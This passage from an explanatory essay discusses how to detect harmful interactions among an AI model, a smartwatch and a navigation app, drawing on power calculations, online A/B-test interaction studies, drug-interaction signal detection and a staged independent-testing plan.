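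Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The true term must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors away from zero. For a term of 21 per 10,000, or 0.0021, this gives

n = 2.80² × 0.00529 / 0.0021² ≈ 9,400.

With eight groups, the trial needs about 75,000 trips. It would need more if each person made many trips, because trips by the same person resemble each other.

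About 50 people would fall ill during the trial, 28 of them in the group with all three products. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve that, especially since the researchers already suspect that the combination is harmful. The effect in this example is also large, and if every risk were a tenth as high, the trial would need ten times as many trips. To detect the difference of 1 per 10,000 between the assistant and the watch alone, researchers would need about 3.5 million trips.

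A smaller trial could test only whether the full combination exceeds the limit of 10. It would need about 3,400 trips with all three products active. If the risk were at the limit, researchers would expect 3 or 4 illnesses, so 8 or more would be strong evidence that the risk is higher. The trial would not show whether the products interact or whether one of them alone causes the extra illnesses. Researchers would have to repeat it for every other combination of products, and it would still make about ten people ill.

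### Substitutes for injuries

Testers therefore have to measure something more common than injuries or run tests that hurt nobody. They could count near misses, such as a walker having to sit down halfway, measure early signs, such as a high body temperature, or test on simulated users.

Suppose a certain rise in body temperature occurs 20 times as often as heat illness in each of the eight groups. The same calculation then gives about 450 trips per group, or 3,600 in total instead of 75,000.

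The saving depends on the words "in every one of the eight groups". People with a deadline may ignore the first signs of overheating and press on. Suppose that one in 20 overheated walkers falls ill in the other seven groups, but one in five does with all three products. The 30 illnesses in that group would then correspond to only 150 cases of overheating, where a constant ratio would give 600. The three-way term for overheating would be

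150 − 100 − 80 − 120 + 40 + 60 + 40 − 20 = −30 per 10,000 trips.

A trial that counted overheating would make the three products together look slightly safer than expected from the pairs, while the true term for illness is +21. Before relying on a substitute, researchers have to check that it leads to injury equally often under each combination, or at least know how that rate changes.

The same goes for simulated users, because someone has to compare their choices with those of real people. Researchers can make some of these comparisons on cool days or gentle slopes, where nobody is in danger, but they then have to assume that people behave similarly in the heat or on steep slopes.

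### Overlapping experiments online

Internet companies already run so many A/B tests at the same time that users see thousands of different combinations. On a typical day in 2013, Microsoft's search engine Bing was running more than 250 tests, and almost every user was in about 15 of them. If each test compares two versions, 15 tests allow 32,768 combinations, and most users get one that nobody has examined.

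Some changes clearly should not be combined. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* gives the example of one test that turns an advertisement's text red and another that turns its background red. Each may work well alone, but users who get both changes cannot read the advertisement.

*Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer, 2010) describes a system Google built to keep clashing changes apart. Engineers sort the search engine's settings into layers, putting settings that might clash, such as text colour and background colour, in the same layer. A search request can be in only one experiment per layer, so it never gets two clashing changes, while experiments in different layers overlap freely. The method works only if engineers know in advance which settings might clash and one company controls all the settings.

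Microsoft later checked how often clashes happen without such separation. Its analysts examined every pair of tests running on a single day in each of four products, all of which run hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For each pair and each measure of success, they compared the effect of one change among users with and without the other change. After correcting for chance results among the hundreds of thousands of comparisons, they found no interactions in three of the products. In the fourth, they found interactions in about 1 in 50,000 comparisons, and none of these interactions involved a change that clearly helped one group of users and clearly harmed the other.

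This is good evidence that most pairs of changes to a product can be tested side by side. Interactions were far more common among the telephone features in Griffeth's study, but those features all shared one call and a few signals, whereas a new order of search results and a new page design share little except the screen. The rate of interaction seems to depend heavily on how much the parts share. A tester with limited money can therefore skip most pairs of products and focus on those that share a channel, such as the brakes, an alarm's loudspeaker or the user's body.

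Microsoft's result is weaker evidence about harm. The company's analysts wanted to know whether to release a change, and they acknowledge that they could have missed small differences, such as an effect of 10% in one group and 11% in the other. A contrast of 1 illness per 10,000 trips is even smaller. A company with millions of users could detect it, but only if the company recorded illnesses, and website tests usually measure how people use the product. OpenAI's tests of the April 2025 update similarly measured whether users liked it.

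The analysis covered only pairs, but a pairwise comparison can detect part of a three-way effect if some users have the third product and others don't. The contrast between the assistant and the watch is 1 without the navigation app and 30 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 22 with it. If half of the users have the app, the average contrast is 11.5, but if only one in a hundred has it, the average is 1.2 and the danger is very hard to detect.

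Averages of this kind can also mislead a company about its own product. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026), written at LinkedIn, warns that overlapping tests can produce estimates that match no version the company could release. In the walker's case, the assistant adds 1 to the risk of someone with neither of the other products, 2 for someone with only one of them, and 24 for someone with both. If the four kinds of user are equally common, a test of the assistant would show an average increase of 7.25, which is wrong for all of them. Hosseini proposes a way to estimate the effects of several experiments jointly, which requires records of which user was in which experiment. LinkedIn has these records for its own site, but no company has them for all three of the walker's products.

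### A pair of drugs that regulators had not suspected

Drug safety has a longer record of finding harmful combinations of different companies' products. Companies cannot test every pair of drugs before sale, so regulators collect reports of side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and researchers search these reports for pairs that may be harmful. *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods* explains that researchers generally look for a higher risk when two drugs are taken together than when either is taken alone, although the exact criteria differ by method.

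The best-known find concerns paroxetine, an antidepressant, and pravastatin, which lowers cholesterol. In 2011 Nicholas Tatonetti, Russ Altman and colleagues, then at Stanford University, searched the FDA's reports for pairs of drugs whose side effects resembled those of disturbed blood sugar, and this pair stood out. They then checked it in three further steps:

1. They looked up patients who had taken both drugs in the records of three medical centres. Among 135 patients without diabetes and 104 with it, blood glucose was higher after they had started the second drug. The average rise was 19 mg/dl overall and 48 mg/dl in people with diabetes.
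2. They looked at patients who had taken only one of the drugs, or other pairs of the same types, and found no such rise.
3. They gave the drugs to mice that a fatty diet had made resistant to insulin. Glucose rose markedly only in the mice that got both.

Researchers later found a possible trace of the same effect in a year of web searches from before the discovery. Pharmacy Times' *Web search data can help reveal adverse drug interactions* reports that about 10% of people who searched for both drugs also searched for signs of high blood sugar, such as "blurry vision". The figure was about 5% for paroxetine, 4% for pravastatin and 0.3% for all users. The interaction contrast is only 10 − 5 − 4 + 0.3 = 1.3 percentage points, even though the figure for both drugs is about double that for either one. Much of that contrast could be rounding error, since the percentages are rounded.

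Later studies of patients have not supported the finding. A review of 2,149 patient records in Palo Alto, California, found no significant difference in glucose between people taking this pair of drugs and people taking 19 similar pairs, though only 65 patients had taken both drugs. *Incidence of type 2 diabetes among patients* used two larger insurance databases, with 288,678 and 443,137 new users of either drug. Compared with people on pravastatin alone, those on both drugs had 1.05 times the risk of developing diabetes in one database and 0.94 times in the other. Compared with people on paroxetine alone, the ratios were 1.03 and 1.02.

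The insurance study is not conclusive either. Its average follow-up was short, so glucose could have risen without leading to a diagnosis of diabetes in that time. *Type II Diabetes Mellitus in Patients Exposed to Pravastatin and Paroxetine*, the study's entry in the register of GSK, which sold paroxetine, shows that the study excluded people who already had diabetes, the group with the largest rise in glucose in 2011. The two drugs together may still raise glucose in some patients, but the evidence is much weaker than it seemed after the mouse experiments.

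Few suspected side effects get even this much attention. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* followed up 56 that researchers had published on the basis of such reports, and its search of the medical literature found no study that confirmed any of them. One later study contradicted a suspected link. A pool of incident reports about AI products would probably accumulate unresolved suspicions too, unless someone had the money and records to check them.

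Hospital records can help. In *An innovative method to strengthen evidence for potential drug safety signals*, the Dutch centre for drug side effects and a university hospital in Leiden searched patients' files, including doctors' free-text notes, for more cases of a suspected reaction. They included two already confirmed reactions to test whether the search could detect a real one. But doctors' notes, which list a patient's medicines, seldom mention which apps the patient was using.

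### A staged plan for the assistant, watch and navigation app

Testing the three products together would require an organisation that none of their makers controls, such as a consumer-testing laboratory. The test can start with the steps that endanger nobody and involve real users only at the end.

The laboratory first maps the channels that products share by listing everything each product can do and which channels this affects, such as the calendar or the user's body. Products with no channel in common need no joint test. The makers have this information and could publish it without revealing any code, and European law already gives them a reason to think about foreseeable combinations. However, they do not know which products people combine. Each person has a *composed deployment*, the set of products they use together, with their settings and versions, and only their own devices hold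 anything close to the full list. If enough users agreed to share it, the laboratory could test the most common sets first.

Engineers then analyse the mapped combinations on paper, for example with STPA. They also check whether the other products guarantee what each product assumes, as in an assume-guarantee contract. The laboratory would keep the analysis and ask the makers, under a confidentiality agreement, for details such as when the watch holds back a prompt.

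The next stage runs the real products with test accounts. Three products, each on or off, form only eight combinations, so the laboratory can test them all. Suppose the analysis has also picked out seven conditions: a hot day, a steep route, little shade, a tight deadline, a user with a heart condition, a phone in silent mode and a low battery. Six tests cover every pair of conditions, so repeating them for each combination of products takes 48 tests instead of 1,024. At least one of the 48 has all three products active on a hot day with a steep route. No one has to walk the route, because the laboratory can collect the booking, the prompt and the route and estimate how much strain the whole plan would cause.

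When a test fails, the laboratory has to work out which products contributed. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (Dubslaff, Weis and colleagues, 2022) defines a cause using only the test results. A set of choices is a cause if every permitted combination that includes them shows the problem, and if this stops being true when any one of the choices is left open. For the walker, with a limit of 10, the only cause is having all three products on. With a stricter limit of 4.5, there would be two causes, the assistant with the watch and the watch with the navigation app. The watch is in both, so its maker would be the obvious one to approach first. The laboratory would keep the complete logs and send each maker a description of the failure and the logs for its own product.

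Forty-eight tests cannot cover every temperature, gradient and meeting time. A search in simulation can cover more of the conditions between them, much as FITEST did for the car. The makers would keep their code, while the laboratory would hold the simulator and the results. The laboratory should publish how well the simulated users match real ones, because a poor match would make the findings unreliable.

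Real users get the new version only after that, a few at a time. Google does something similar in its data centres, where many programs share each machine. Google Cloud describes experiments that apply a change to whole machines, typically 1% of them at first, because testing one program at a time misses the effects on the other programs on the machine. For consumer products, the equivalent of a machine is a person together with all the products they use.

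Suppose the assistant has a million users, its maker releases an update to 1% of them, and one user in 20 also has the watch and the navigation app. The update then reaches 500 people who have all three. If each makes one trip like the walker's every day, in about a week they make the 3,400 trips needed to detect a risk of 30 per 10,000 trips, and about ten of them fall ill. Releasing the update to everyone at once would have made about 1,000 people ill in the same week.

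The maker could still miss the problem. If the other 9,500 people in the first group use only the assistant, with a risk of 2 per 10,000, the average for the whole group is 3.4, well below the limit. To find the problem, someone has to separate users by the other products they have. The maker holds records of its own product, the phone's operating system may have a list of the others, and the user or a doctor knows about the illness. An independent body could receive only anonymous counts for each combination and stop the release when illnesses pass a number agreed in advance.

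After full release, the remaining information comes from people who report that something went wrong. The drug reports show what a useful form must ask for. *Comprehensive pharmacovigilance assessment of pairwise drug–drug interactions and acute pancreatitis* had to count two drugs as taken together whenever they appeared in the same report, because the reports did not give exact dates of use. Some patients may have stopped one drug before starting the other. The study also examined only pairs. A report on the walker should therefore list every active product with its version and settings, what each one advised or did and when, and which advice the user followed. The user's phone could fill in much of this automatically and let the user check it before sending.

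A regulator or an independent safety body would have to hold the pooled reports, because each maker has a commercial reason to blame the other products. It would also need figures on how many people use each combination without trouble. Ten reports about one trio of products would be alarming if a thousand people use it, but much less so if ten million do. The reports would reveal much about people's health and movements, so the body should keep the details to itself and give the makers only what they need to fix their products.
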